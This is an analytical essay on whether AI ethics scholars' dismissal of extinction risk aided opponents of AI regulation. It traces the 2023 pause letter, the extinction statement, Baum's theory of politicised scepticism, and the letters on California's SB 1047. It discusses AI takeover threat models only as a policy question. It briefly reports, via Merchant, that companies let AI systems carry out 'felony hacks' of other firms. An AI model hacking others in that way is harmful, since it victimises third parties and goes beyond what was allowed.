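# Whether AI ethics critiques of existential-risk framing aided opponents of AI regulation

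## The dispute over existential risk and what would count as aid

People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which dangers the law should address first. Some believe that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans, and they want laws to guard against this. Others regard that prospect as speculation and want laws that address present harms such as discrimination, surveillance, deepfakes, labour exploitation and environmental damage. Since 2023, members of the second group have called the first group's warnings hype or a distraction. Companies, investors and think tanks that resist AI regulation have used similar language to oppose limits on the most advanced models. Did the second group's criticism help those opponents, and if so, how much?

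### How extinction became a political subject

Existential-risk framing means presenting advanced AI mainly as a possible cause of human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, distinguish disasters that people cause, for instance by using AI to design a pathogen, from those in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human interests and resists correction. Catastrophic risk is a wider class that includes very large harms, such as mass-casualty weapons or attacks on infrastructure, even if they do not threaten human survival. Swoboda and colleagues found that people on both sides blur such terms. Opponents of a bill against catastrophic risks can exploit this confusion by responding as if only extinction were at stake.

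The idea is decades old, but two texts brought it into politics. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter raised the risks of losing control of civilisation and of "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity, as well as propaganda and lost jobs. It closed with a list of quite ordinary regulatory measures: dedicated regulators, outside audits, watermarks on synthetic media, and liability for harm.

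The second text was much shorter, a 22-word statement released on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The centre added in the release that harms people already feel need attention too, but the statement itself did not mention them.

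Politicians took up the subject within months. Matt O'Shaughnessy recorded in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023) that by September the British prime minister had spoken of "superintelligent" AI and members of Congress had heard about it in hearings. Britain was preparing an international summit on AI safety. At a U.S. Senate forum that December, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer mentioned the pause letter in his opening remarks and asked whether AI could help someone create a deadly new pathogen.

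### Who the critics are

AI ethics critics are scholars and advocates who reject existential-risk framing and favour regulation of present harms. The term excludes people who reject the framing but want no regulation.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on large language models, with two colleagues. The organisers of the pause letter cited the paper, and the four promptly objected to the letter. Gebru joined Google in 2018 and, after the company dismissed her, founded the non-profit Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Alex Hanna, also formerly of Google, directs DAIR's research. *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*, in Communications of the ACM, profiles the institute. Deborah Raji studies how AI systems fail in use. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), she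 and Roel Dobbe examined real incidents and concluded that the existing vocabulary of AI safety captures some of them but must also cover a system's social setting. Both wrote the paper while at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group focused on the power of large technology firms.

The group does not share a single view. AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that works on present harms, states in its position paper that it takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to making them the sole focus. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that the division into "ethics" and "safety" camps is a caricature, and that people in both camps support many of the same policy proposals.

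Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, agree with the AI ethics critics on some points but not others. They too attack exaggerated claims about AI. However, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Narayanan, Seth Lazar and Jeremy Howard accept that recent advances may have made a rogue AI system more probable, but they think a "rogue human" with an AI system is a more likely and earlier danger. Bender and Hanna, by contrast, call the idea of a rogue machine a fantasy.

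Scientists in industry who doubt catastrophe are a different group. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, published *Fear of an AI Apocalypse Is Distracting Us From the Real Task* (2018) five years before the pause letter. A vice president at Google Research co-wrote Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and puts present harms first. Such scientists can sound exactly like AI ethics critics, but they work at companies that build AI, and their doubts about catastrophe are weak evidence of what regulation they would accept.

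The deregulatory opponents, on the other side, are companies, investors, trade groups, think tanks and officials who resist legal limits on the most capable models, and often other AI rules too. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) distinguishes the two sides by comparing a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen with DAIR's statement of its research philosophy and a third text on existential risk. Andreessen treats regulation as an obstacle to growth. DAIR wants technology that answers to marginalised communities, and it reserves the right to refuse harmful systems. One text per group is a small sample, but the comparison clearly shows that the critics and the deregulatory opponents want different laws, even though both oppose the existential-risk camp.

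### Three claims that often travel together

The distraction claim is that talk of existential risk draws attention and resources away from present harms. Bender and Hanna make this claim in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by management software, and accuse corporate labs of steering regulators toward "imaginary scenarios". O'Shaughnessy explains how this can happen. The voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI developers in 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so they left products already on sale largely unaffected.

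That example shows a narrow set of commitments, but not that fear of extinction caused the narrowness. Swoboda and colleagues make the same objection to the claim as a whole. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that talk of extinction drove the increase, and the success of ChatGPT explains it more simply. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the answer, but they are right that evidence of causation is missing.

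The hype claim is that warnings of catastrophe exaggerate what AI can do and so help to sell it. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, told Popular Science that the extinction statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) make the same point in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, arguing that anyone who proclaims that a technology can destroy civilisation also certifies its power, and therefore its market value. Whether a warning is exaggerated is a separate question from whether it helps to sell AI, since a company may profit from a true warning and someone with nothing to sell may issue a mistaken one. Volunteers who helped to draft the extinction statement replied in TIME that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry.

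According to the capture claim, which concerns the content of law, large AI firms promote fear of catastrophe to obtain rules that shut out competitors. At the time of the British summit, Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, spoke of "complete industry capture" of the conversation and predicted regulation that would entrench the industry further. Her colleague Sarah Myers West similarly observed, in an interview that the institute reproduced, that OpenAI asks for rules on models above some threshold, which exempts everything it already sells. More recent work on the subject includes *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026).

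Kak and Myers West conclude that the law should be stricter with large firms. Someone who shares their suspicion can instead conclude that legislators should reject any new duty on developers, because small firms could not afford to comply. Opponents of regulation can probably adopt this claim more easily than the other two.

### Limits on models and rules on uses

Frontier limits are legal duties or prohibitions on developers of the most capable AI models, such as requirements to get a licence before training or run safety tests before release. They apply based on the model's power or the scale of its training, regardless of how anyone later uses it. The central American case is SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

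Rules on uses depend on the setting in which AI is used. More than 20 US cities and states have banned or restricted facial recognition by police, as Prospect reported, regardless of how large or advanced the software was. The draft of the European Union's AI law that Jenna Burrell discussed in Tech Policy Press in 2023 also included bans on certain uses, particularly in policing. A person can consistently want strict rules on uses and have no interest in limits on frontier models, or the reverse. Federal pre-emption, which blocks states from making or enforcing their own AI laws, can remove both kinds of rules at once, so the two camps have a common interest in opposing it even where they agree on little else.

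### Four ways to help an opponent without meaning to

Both sides face accusations of unintentionally helping the AI industry. In a report on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the AI Now Institute says that those who warn most loudly of existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along. According to a *Nature* editorial that the institute reproduced, doomsday talk "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The accusation that critics of existential-risk framing helped the industry needs the same standard of proof, and it could be true in four ways.

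- A critic can supply an argument. The opponent takes over a line of reasoning that it lacked, or had only in a weaker form. Socher's article of 2018 is a warning here, since people in industry were making the distraction claim well before the disputes of 2023.
- A critic can lend authority. The opponent already has the argument, but a legislator may give it more weight when it comes from a professor known for work on discrimination than when it comes from a trade association.
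- A critic can divide the supporters of a bill. Legislators who watch two groups of would-be regulators quarrel may decide to wait, or may feel free to side with industry.
- A critic can withhold support, by staying silent or neutral when an endorsement would have helped.

There is some evidence of division between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. This shows only that the two groups seldom write together, and they may still lobby together. Withheld support is the hardest of the four to assess, because almost no one endorses any given bill. Silence is meaningful when an endorsement could have swayed someone and either the sponsors asked for help or the critic usually endorses such bills. Even then, the critic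 may have had a good reason, such as a badly drafted bill.

### How strong a finding can be

The weakest finding is that a critic and an opponent of regulation say much the same thing. At the Senate forum of December 2023, Janet Haven of Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, told senators that policy should address urgent present issues and not "the hypothetical risks of an unknown future". In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, urged them to stay clear-eyed about grandiose claims. Each could have reached her position without the other.

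Documented use is a stronger finding, in which an opponent of frontier limits cites, quotes or invites a critic. Influence on a decision is stronger still, and means that someone with a say over the law gave weight to what the critic said or did. The strongest finding is that the law would have come out differently without the critic's words or actions.

An invented case shows the differences between similar wording, documented use, influence on a decision and a changed outcome. Suppose a state senator proposes that developers of the largest models test them for help with biological weapons. A sociologist, Professor Ames, has told a newspaper that stories about killer robots keep lawmakers from regulating hiring software. A trade association then writes to the senate that it should tackle real problems and leave science fiction alone. This is only similar wording, and the association may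 never have heard of Ames. If the association quotes Ames by name in its letter, the use is documented. Now suppose that the committee chair, who had been undecided, votes against the bill, and a memo by her staff shows that the quotation decided her vote. Ames has then influenced a decision, despite wanting more regulation and never having mentioned the bill. Whether her vote changed the outcome depends on the count. If the committee rejected the bill by nine votes to two, it made no difference. If the count was six to five, her vote stopped the bill in committee, though a governor determined to veto it would have stopped it later.

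Theory can explain how critics might have helped opponents of regulation, but cannot show that they did. Comparing texts can reveal similar wording, though the history of deregulatory rhetoric may reveal an older source for it. Letters, footnotes and witness lists can establish that opponents used the critics' work. Showing that it influenced a decision requires evidence from the people who decided, such as memos, interviews or a veto message, and public explanations deserve some suspicion because politicians choose reasons that sound good. The critics' public positions can establish whether they endorsed, opposed or ignored a bill, but not, on their own, whether they influenced the decision. Experiments and surveys can show whether this kind of argument changes opinion in general, and citation data can show how widely the critics' work spread, but neither can establish what happened to a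 particular bill. Showing that the critics changed an outcome requires the votes or the veto, the reasons behind them, and a credible account of what would have happened if the critics had said something else.

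## The argument that honest scepticism can serve opponents of regulation

Five years before the pause letter, Seth Baum (2018) asked in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* whether opponents of regulation might one day exploit scepticism towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Baum directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilisation. He took no side on whether the sceptics were right.

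### Doubt as a political tool

Baum distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims at better understanding, from politicised scepticism, which people voice in public for another purpose, such as protecting a product or a research budget. Both motives can lie behind the same statement. Even when a doubt is honest, a lobbyist can repeat it for reasons its author would strongly oppose.

The argument draws on the tobacco industry's example. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to ask for more evidence instead of fighting the findings on cancer directly, as Kayser-Bril (2026) recounts in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. The method is to insist that the science is unsettled and that government therefore has no grounds to regulate yet. It targets officials and the public, so it can succeed without convincing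 any scientists. Companies and ideological opponents of regulation later used it on acid rain and global warming.

In 2018 Baum found little of this in AI. Nobody was running advertising campaigns against worries about superintelligence, and most of the argument took place in journals. He did find hints of it. Some AI researchers played down grand predictions because earlier ones had failed and cost the field its funding. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company had dismissed the danger while running firms with an obvious stake in AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker had also dismissed it, for reasons Baum thought poor. Pinker was still defending scepticism in October 2026, when the blogger Scott Alexander replied to him in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

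Baum nevertheless expected the tactic to work unusually well if anyone tried it. The people who know most about AI also build it, so many of the experts have a reason to dislike restrictions. It is as if tobacco agronomists were the ones studying lung cancer. The uncertainty is hard to remove because nobody can safely test a machine that might cause a catastrophe simply by existing. Some of the firms also own the platforms where the public would debate the issue. Finally, many AI sceptics are not paid by any company. They could be especially persuasive because audiences see no conflict of interest, and others could use their words dishonestly.

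The accusation against the AI ethics critics rests on that last point, which Baum offered as a conjecture, without measuring how persuasive anyone was. He was also mainly describing computer scientists who wanted to protect their field, whereas the AI ethics critics want more regulation. The tobacco comparison fits them badly for the same reason. A closer parallel would be an imaginary fire-safety campaigner in 1954 who called the cancer scare a distraction from the house fires that cigarettes start. She would have wanted stricter laws on cigarettes, but a tobacco company could still have quoted only her remark about cancer.

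Baum also allowed for the reverse, that companies might voice concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their concern for the environment. His theory is therefore a poor guide to any particular firm's motives, since it fits both firms that dismiss the danger and firms that proclaim it. It is more useful as advice to honest sceptics. Baum suggested that they consider who is inviting them to speak, and decline when the host wants to use them as a political tool.

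Whether the sceptics helped opponents of regulation is a separate question from whether they are right about extinction, because a claim's truth does not determine whether it is useful to lobbyists. Baum accepted that superintelligence might never arrive or might turn out harmless, and that some regulation might deserve to fail even if the danger is real. If the sceptics are right, they deserve less blame for any help they gave, since there is little wrong with telling the truth about a bill that rests on a mistake.

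At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian that big technology companies were drawing attention away from existential risk to avoid meaningful regulation. He compared their lobbying with that of the tobacco industry. His institute repeated the charge in its newsletter, *Notes on the AI Seoul Summit*, along with his view that governments can address present harms and catastrophic risks together.

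People in industry had made the distraction claim. Swoboda and colleagues cite Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, for the view that current problems with AI deserve full attention. At Britain's summit in 2023, Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, contrasted "doomsday scenarios" with immediate and tangible risks. Policymakers turned away from existential risk at the Paris summit of 2025, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. But this does not show that lobbying caused the change, and Tegmark's institute campaigns for more attention to existential risk. Tegmark also blamed industry rather than the critics, and if he is right that companies ran the campaign themselves, they may not have needed help from scholars.

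### The accusation in four steps

To bring the AI ethics critics into the story, an accuser has to establish all of the following:

1. The critics dismissed catastrophic risk in public.
2. Opponents of frontier limits needed that argument, or the authority of the people who made it.
3. The opponents took it from the critics and not from sources of their own.
4. It moved decisions.

The accusation is true only if every step holds, so it is less likely than any single step. Someone who gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole accusation about a 24% chance.

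The argument assumes that the critics dismissed catastrophic risk, and they did dismiss at least some claims about it. Besides the remarks by Bender, Hanna and DAIR's Dylan Baker, Swoboda and colleagues cite Gebru, who in June 2023 described the extinction story as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI. They also quote Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who called the idea of AI destroying humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and said it took attention away from what matters now.

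The best objection is that these remarks concern extinction and rogue machines, which are only part of catastrophic risk. A person can dismiss the idea of a murderous superintelligence and still want a law against models that help make nerve gas. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026), Brian Merchant, a technology journalist on the left, tells readers that AI will not kill everyone, but he also writes that companies have allowed their AI systems to carry out "felony hacks" of other firms. The objection narrows the accusation but does not refute it, because opponents of regulation can blur the distinction between extinction and other catastrophic risks.

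**Opponents needed the sceptics' arguments or their authority.** Opponents already had plenty of arguments that did not come from ethics research. Rules cost money and may slow research, and rival countries may not adopt them. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as Swoboda and colleagues note, he cited the burden on California's AI companies and the possible harm to innovation. An industry with those arguments and experienced lobbyists can manage without ethics researchers' views on existential risk, but it cannot get disinterested testimony from people it pays. It is therefore more plausible that sceptics gave opponents authority than arguments, at least if Baum was right about unpaid sceptics.

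Opponents of regulation need not have taken their doubts about existential risk from AI ethics critics. Industry's doubts predate even Socher's 2018 article. In 2016 Schmidt asked whether people would not notice a computer trying to exterminate them and turn it off, though by 2023 he had come to see AI as an existential risk, mainly through malicious use. Libertarians also have their own reasons to distrust rules that favour large firms. In the libertarian magazine Reason, Matthew Petti (*The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe*, 2026) blames the fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated, a view he could easily have reached without AI ethicists.

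Opponents of regulation can use a critic's argument without citing her, so an accuser may never be able to show where they got it. But to use a professor's authority, they have to name her or put her in front of an audience. If the critics lent authority to opponents, the letters on SB 1047 are an obvious place to look for their names.

It is unclear whether sceptics' critiques changed policy decisions, and one sceptic's account suggests that sceptics had trouble persuading anybody. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) reports that people who raise doubts about superhuman AI in policy discussions tend to apologise for sounding sceptical. He thinks the existential-risk movement has been much more persuasive to lawmakers and journalists than his own side has. Brookings gives the opposite impression, that policymakers tend to dismiss existential-risk concerns as overblown.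 Both may be right about the people they describe. In either case, a legislator who repeats a critic's phrase may have decided because of the bill's cost and found the phrase afterwards.

### If AI is fake, there is nothing to limit

Critics could also help opponents of regulation by convincing its potential supporters that there is nothing to regulate. In February, Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) made this kind of argument about left-wing intellectuals, mostly American, in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*. He quotes The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1, all describing large language models as machines that merely predict or rearrange words. He traces the idea mainly to Bender. *Stochastic Parrots* has around 8,000 citations, and its image of a bird that talks without understanding has spread to people who have never heard of the paper.

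Kagan-Kans argues that this scepticism easily leads to inaction. "If AI is fake, nothing needs to be done except dispel the myth", he writes, and even that may be unnecessary if the bubble is about to burst on its own. In autumn 2025, n+1 predicted that AI progress would stall. Within weeks, developers released three models that, in his view, made AI capable of changing daily life.

Kagan-Kans compares this attitude with climate denial. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, which sounds too little to matter until one learns how it absorbs heat, and predicting the next word sounds trivial until one considers what a system must learn to do it well. He also points out that Bender's claim is philosophical. She holds that a system trained only on the form of language cannot in principle learn meaning, so no improvement in performance could refute her, yet many who repeat her conclusion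 mistake it for a measurement of what the models can do. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, counts the proof of the Riemann hypothesis among AI's results of 2026. These results have made the premise that the systems are mere autocomplete outdated, but they don't show how large the risk is or whether the critics helped opponents of regulation.

Even if AI is "fake", it may still need regulation. Governments regulate many products because they do not work. A hiring program that cannot tell good applicants from bad ones is a reason for a law, and Bender and Hanna want rules on AI even though they call it a con. The argument is stronger against limits on frontier models. If greater capability could never make a model dangerous, a legal duty to test for dangerous capabilities would be pointless. However, Kagan-Kans himself gives a reason to doubt that this view decided votes. He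 finds that left-of-centre politicians take AI more seriously than the intellectuals do, and names Senator Bernie Sanders and Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress on AI regulation.

Merchant disagrees with this whole account in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, his reply to Kagan-Kans. He points to polls in which Americans are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, to successful local campaigns against data centres, and to majority support for AI laws in New York, Colorado and California. He argues that much of this comes from left-liberal criticism of AI's effects on workers, artists and electricity supplies. He suspects that people who accuse the left of ignorance want to change the terms of the debate. Later events have supported his view of public opinion. In *A generative election* (2026), he reports that voters sided against data centres in 40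 of 41 ballot measures in November.

It is harder to say who created that mood. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) describes hostility to AI across generations and parties, and cites a Gallup survey in which only 18% of people aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about the technology. In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman holds the companies partly responsible. He argues that people expect AI to do terrible things because the firms selling it told them it would, partly to impress investors. Merchant also concedes that AI executives did some of the left's work of turning people against AI.

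Banning a data centre also places no safety duty on the developer of a frontier model. Merchant has a good answer to the charge that the left was not paying attention, but it does not address the narrower charge that scepticism about AI's powers reduced support for limits on frontier models.

Catherine Bracy's reply is more awkward for the sceptics, because she works on present harms herself. Her organisation, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 labour, civil rights, consumer and other left-leaning groups in California. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy finds Merchant persuasive on how much ground the left holds but mostly sides with Kagan-Kans. Anyone who works on AI policy on the left, she writes, has to admit that the view of AI as a trick is widespread. She calls the instinct to dismiss AI "a real political liability", because a movement cannot win public support for its plans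 for a technology it has declared unimportant. She thinks this is true almost regardless of whether AI is about to match human abilities.

Bracy's testimony is probably better evidence than a selection of magazine quotations, since she deals with these groups in her work. But she describes a failure to tell the public a convincing story, and she names no bill that failed because sceptics stayed away. She also complains that AI safety groups "seem to save their harshest critiques for us", so the sceptics are not solely to blame for any missing alliance. The two camps can also work together, as they did when she helped write a shared declaration at a conference that the Future of Life Institute organised in New Orleans.

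### The same accusation in reverse

Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at AlgorithmWatch, reverses the tobacco comparison, arguing that AI executives draw attention to a harm that nobody has seen, whereas cigarette makers asked for more research into one that was already visible. The executives do this, he argues, so that present harms look small and only the makers of the technology seem fit to control it.

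He offers a sequence of events. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in AI development, but none of them paused. Earlier official documents on AI risk, such as an American one from 2016 and a European one from 2021, had not mentioned the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. Some months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

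Kayser-Bril's argument is suggestive, but like Tegmark's version, it infers a cause from an order of events. He attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who were only two of its many signatories. The AI Act also received its final approval in May 2024, a year after the statement, so talk of extinction did not prevent it from becoming law. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they conspired.

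Swoboda and colleagues test the distraction claim more systematically. In their reconstruction of the argument, talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, it lets executives who favour self-regulation dominate the policy debate, it lets companies frame that debate around the future, and it leads politicians to legislate for the future. The argument also assumes that anything with these effects distracts from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

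Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they were also prominent in tobacco and energy policy, where they usually played risks down, and their wealth is enough to explain their prominence. Companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased pictures from its Gemini image generator "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. Politicians act on present harms too, as Newsom did when he signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems in the same period that he vetoed SB 1047. Nor is attention a fixed quantity. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis which reported that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread. They concede that some distraction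 may occur, for instance where one view of risk favours cleaning biased training data and another treats this as useless.

Their analysis weakens the claim as they state it, though a critic could still claim just one of the four effects. Some of their evidence is thin. They mention a complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks, and infer that the company was suppressing talk of harm rather than exploiting it, but a company could easily do both. Steady interest in AI ethics also doesn't show how much more interest there might have been otherwise.

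If attention to extinction does not distract from present harms, then attention to present harms does not distract from limits on frontier AI, and the AI ethics critics did no damage merely by asking people to look at wrongful arrests. People who use this defence and still accuse the critics have to base the accusation on what the critics said about the danger itself. Calling a warning hype lowers its credibility, and that can hurt a bill even when there is enough attention for both concerns.

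Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* rebuts the hype, distraction and capture claims together. It appeared in October 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down and the researcher Jacob Coxon left the company, accusing it of "gambling with our lives". Alexander (2026) answers people who suspect a plot by arguing that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the executives were worried before they had companies, and that such a plot would be very stupid.

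His evidence on expert opinion is good. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* traces the story of a coming superintelligence to "corridors of power" and denies that it has much to do with scientific consensus, which is hard to reconcile with these results. They fall short of a consensus, but they show that the fear is common among researchers who have no company to promote.

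Alexander cites the record of a 2013 debate about superintelligence in which Amodei took part, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This record makes it very unlikely that Amodei's fear is entirely invented. It is weaker evidence about Musk. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) reports that Musk first called Coxon's resignation a "psy op" and then roughly agreed with Coxon about the odds of extinction.

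Whether the plot would be stupid depends on its aim. If the aim was to raise share prices, it went badly. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave up the company's plan to sell shares to the public that year, citing "everything happening with [AI] safety", though he may have had other reasons. This is weaker evidence against the claim that the companies sought regulatory capture, because a company can lose investors and still gain from a rule that removes its competitors. The venture capitalist Roger McNamee, whom Legum quotes, guesses that Anthropic and OpenAI want the government to ban cheaper open-source rivals in the name of safety.

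Sincerity also proves less than Alexander's rebuttal requires. Two weeks later, in *Against SURA* (2026), Alexander replied to people who say that worried companies should simply stop. If the world fails to agree on a pause, he wrote, he would want the companies that take safety seriously to be as far ahead as possible, so that they could use their lead to make their systems safe. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and admires Alexander, objects that this is much the same in practice as the openly nationalist case for racing ahead. The comparison is a little unfair, because Alexander prefers a global pause. But Buterin has found the weak point in the rebuttal, which is that a person can honestly fear AI and, because of that fear, want a particular company to win. Likewise, one can ask whom the AI ethics critics helped without doubting their honesty.

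Merchant, who still accuses the industry of "doom marketing", thinks talk of extinction may also strengthen the movement against big technology companies. In *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (2026), he describes Donald Trump telling the United Nations that America rejects any "globalist scheme of control" for AI, just as weeks of warnings about extinction had made that message less persuasive. He also thinks the same warnings leave Anthropic and OpenAI poised to profit. If he is right, existential-risk framing can both weaken politicians who oppose regulation and enrich the firms that limits on frontier AI would restrict.

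## What the letters against California's SB 1047 cited

Under SB 1047, anyone who spent more than $100 million training an AI model would have had to test whether it could enable catastrophic harm, such as a new biological weapon or a cyberattack that shuts down the electric grid. Developers would also have had to take reasonable steps against any such danger they found and be able to shut down models still in their possession.

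In August 2024, while the State Assembly was considering the bill, members of Congress, trade groups and investors wrote letters opposing it to its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, to the Assembly's speaker and to Governor Newsom. Most of these letters have footnotes or links, so they are the best evidence of whose work the bill's opponents relied on, or wanted readers to think they relied on.

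### Lofgren and the study of open models

Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which has jurisdiction over AI. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, she objected that the science of testing AI for safety was in its infancy (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She predicted that developers would stop releasing open models if they had to answer for what other people did with them, and that companies might withhold products from California. She also called the bill "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and complained that it largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs.

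The last objection uses the distraction claim, originally a complaint about public debate, as a reason to reject a particular bill. Lofgren's list of neglected harms resembles what an AI ethics critic might write, but she cited no critic for it. She cited *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) for her statement that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties or producing weapons.

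The paper, by 25 authors, examined models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, anyone can download. It focused on marginal risk, which is how much such a model adds to the risk of misuse compared with closed models or older tools such as web search. To establish this, a study has to describe the threat, assess the existing danger and defences, show what the open model adds, consider how easily people could defend against that, and state its assumptions. The paper applied this test to seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. It concluded that existing research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk in most cases.

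Kapoor and colleagues made a weaker claim than Lofgren's. They warned that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, and that their method cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. They left AI takeover out of their analysis. They also studied only the danger that open models add, whereas SB 1047 covered closed models too, and an open model may add little to the danger from a closed one even if both are dangerous. Lofgren's reading has some support on biological weapons. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that language models gave people no significantly better access to the necessary information than the internet did.

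The paper supported Lofgren better on two points for which she did not cite it. It found that open models considerably increase the risk of non-consensual sexual images, one of the present harms on her list. It also said that duties to control how others use a model are "intrinsically challenging, if not impossible" for open developers to meet, much like her objection to the bill's liability rules. It advised governments to fund independent research and to consider further measures once that research had shown a significant risk. A cautious legislator could fairly read this as advice to wait, but not as a finding that the dangers are imaginary.

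Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan, who write *AI Snake Oil*, are critics of AI hype. Many of the other authors are technical or policy researchers, and some worked for companies with a stake in open models, including Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face.

### Wiener's reply and the letter from eight Democrats

Wiener replied on 11 August with his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He wrote that the bill dealt with catastrophic harms that were "not necessarily existential", such as new pathogens and attacks on the banking system, and not with "Terminator" scenarios. These harms had not happened, but he pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models, and that the largest developers had already promised the White House that they would run safety tests.

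He also denied that California was neglecting present harms. He said that Congress often combines proposals on one topic in a single large bill, while the state legislature considers them one by one. He listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature, on subjects including deepfake pornography, deceptive election material, automated decisions and the labelling of synthetic media. In total, about 30 AI bills were still alive. He added that a number of the technology companies that opposed SB 1047 also opposed some or all of these bills.

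If that is right, those companies could not sincerely have objected to SB 1047 for neglecting present harms. But Wiener named no companies, and he was defending his own bill. His main point is easier to confirm, because the legislature went on to pass other AI laws. According to a lawyer quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024), Newsom signed 17 that year, including measures on deepfakes and labelling. Lofgren was right that SB 1047 did not address discrimination or deepfakes, but nobody had proposed it as the state's only AI law.

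The bill's supporters were partly responsible for the confusion between catastrophe and extinction. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, backed the bill, so a hurried reader might have assumed that the two were about the same thing. Opponents encouraged that assumption. Wiener complained that some of them regularly dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" worried about science fiction, which suggests that opponents were already using the argument when Lofgren wrote her letter.

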